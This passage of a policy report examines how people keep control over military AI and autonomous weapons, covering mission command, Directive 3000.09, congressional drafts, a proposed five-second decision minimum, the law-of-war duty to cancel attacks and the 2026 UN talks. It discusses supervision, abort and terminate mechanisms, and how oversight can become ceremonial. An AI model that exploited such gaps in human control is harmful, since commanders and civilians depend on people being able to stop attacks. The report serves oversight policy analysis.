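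This is sensible, though an approval's expiry will be hard to enforce if commanders already depend on the agent. Richard and colleagues also reviewed methods rather than testing a fielded system, and armed forces may have better, unpublished methods. They leave human supervision for later research to assess, because that requires experiments on people and a stable system for them to learn.

### Command instead of constant control

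If people can't supervise every step, one response is to require less supervision. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) criticise the popular idea of "meaningful human control" because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and officers who micromanage them. They propose that people command machines somewhat as they command subordinates.

Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. The commander sets the aim, roles, constraints and acceptable risk, then monitors progress. They draw mainly on Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility and accountability, while control concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Moving from control to command would therefore leave a person answerable for the result without requiring them to direct each action.

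This describes many real operations better than the image of an officer watching every shot. It would also suit a group of drones whose link may be jammed, because the commander has to decide beforehand what the drones should do if that happens.

But mission command works partly because subordinates understand the reason for their orders. A lieutenant told to destroy launchers in a valley will usually realise that a ceasefire has removed the reason for the attack. A drone given the same order will stop only if engineers and commanders planned for a ceasefire and the drone receives word of it. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They ask whether machines fit the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "yes and no", depending on the machine and its role.

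The Australian doctrine bases trust on competence at the assigned task, which is harder to establish for AI agents. A commander learns how far to trust a lieutenant by watching them in many situations, and can ask them to explain a strange decision. For AI agents, testers can so far support only narrow claims about competence. Meaningful human command is therefore most convincing when the commander turns their intent into limits that a machine can follow, such as an area, a list of target types and an expiry time. Without those limits, "meaningful human command" could describe an officer who is accountable for attacks they can neither predict nor stop.

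### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the revision left the core of the directive unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the directive set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon.

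Some of its requirements resemble the design measures above. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses contact, it must not select new targets by itself, a requirement close to the fourth rule in the drone example. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

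"Appropriate levels" has no formal definition. According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the surroundings. A ship's gun and a drone over a city do need different rules, but an undefined standard is hard to breach because an official can call almost any arrangement appropriate.

A weapon's category can also depend on how a force operates it. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. A force could drop that requirement by changing its procedures, without building a new weapon.

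Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

The public text of the January 2026 AI memo doesn't repeal the directive. But the directive is policy rather than law, so the new board set up by the memo can waive the requirement for human judgement.

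President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. Public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

The June memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. It also orders agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or substantially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a system during a battle, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't shut the system down alone, so the government needs somebody ready to act on the warning. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps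 critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The 2024 law on human action in nuclear orders still applies.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting manual warns that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

### What Congress might change

Congress could turn the directive's main requirement into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would keep the phrase about appropriate human judgement but add requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system would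 have to give them adequate data and record how it selected targets.

The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help engineers fix faults like those that Patriot's operational tests found before 2003. A separate clause would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which another bill proposed to ban.

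The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems under realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, so the draft is meant to set conditions for automation, not to halt it.

An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) called the Senate provision a step forward but wanted more detail to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". His concern is reasonable, because a terminate button would meet the draft's requirement even if the operator had only two seconds to press it. An inspector could confirm only that the button exists unless there were also a way to measure how often operators catch mistakes.

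A provision in the House's draft defense bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including systems that develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

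None of these proposals was law in mid-November. The two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The existing defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

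On 3 December, without waiting for the new bill, the Pentagon published milestones for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to decide can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. Commanders could waive the requirement for a particular mission if they justified doing so, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt.

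A five-second wait for each target would prevent an officer from approving a hundred targets with one click, but one officer could still approve 720 an hour, which is too fast for serious review. Critics thought even the 20 seconds per target described in the disputed account of Lavender was far too short. In its June letter to Congress, the group asked for enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment". This standard is better but harder to enforce, because the time needed depends on the target.

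A common objection to such rules is that an enemy who ignores the minimum can shoot first. This matters in close combat between drones, where a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds, but it matters very little for a cruise missile that flies for an hour.

The waiver partly answers the objection, since commanders can drop the minimum where those seconds matter. But they will be most tempted to waive it on the first day of a war, when they know least about the software. Congress could require a record of every waiver and make each one expire after a day unless a more senior officer renews it.

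The group also wants suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they win a contract. This wouldn't slow any attack, and it might do more good than the five seconds, because an operator who knows that a system does badly in cities has a specific reason to doubt its advice there.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war already requires people to stop some attacks. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The United States hasn't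 ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

The duty applies to an attack whatever software helped to plan it. Its weakness is that what counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances. The law doesn't ban artillery just because a shell can't be recalled. But a force that had the time and means to use a drone with an abort link instead will find it harder to argue that it took every feasible precaution. Similarly, an army that had a month to examine a building can't easily defend a ten-second check.

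The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, adds more specific promises. More than 50 states have endorsed it, agreeing to test military AI throughout its life, train people to understand its limits and reduce automation bias, and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They also promised safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. But it isn't legally binding, nobody inspects compliance, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

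### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have tried to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Their group of experts adopted a set of possible elements for an instrument on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, gives the chair's summary. The elements require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of war. They also call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and require that people be able to understand how the weapon works in different circumstances and what effects to expect.

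Agreement required concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

In November the members had to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'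 pact* reported that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

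The two-year mandate improves on talks without a goal, but any single member can block the result. Some observers therefore want a process outside the convention, as happened with landmines. In October, 163 states supported a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, so a separate treaty might attract many members. It probably wouldn't bind the countries that field the most advanced autonomous weapons, at least at first.

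### Which rules cover decision-support systems?

The rules differ in whether they cover only weapons or also the software that advises people what to attack.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy; update ordered | Yes | No, except where they form part of a weapon system |
| Senate committee draft | Not law | Yes | At least in part, through its provisions on military AI |
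| House draft provision | Not law | Not its main subject | Yes |
| Five-second minimum | Proposal | Yes, with waivers and exemptions | No |
| Duty of precaution | Binding law | Yes | Yes, when people use them to plan or decide on an attack |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| UN elements | Agreed by experts, not binding | Yes | No |

Suppose software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it after 20 seconds, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. The missile isn't an autonomous weapon because a person chose the target, so neither the UN elements nor the directive's senior review would apply to the software that proposed it. The officer still has a legal duty to verify the target, but no binding international rule specifically requires the software to show how old its information is.
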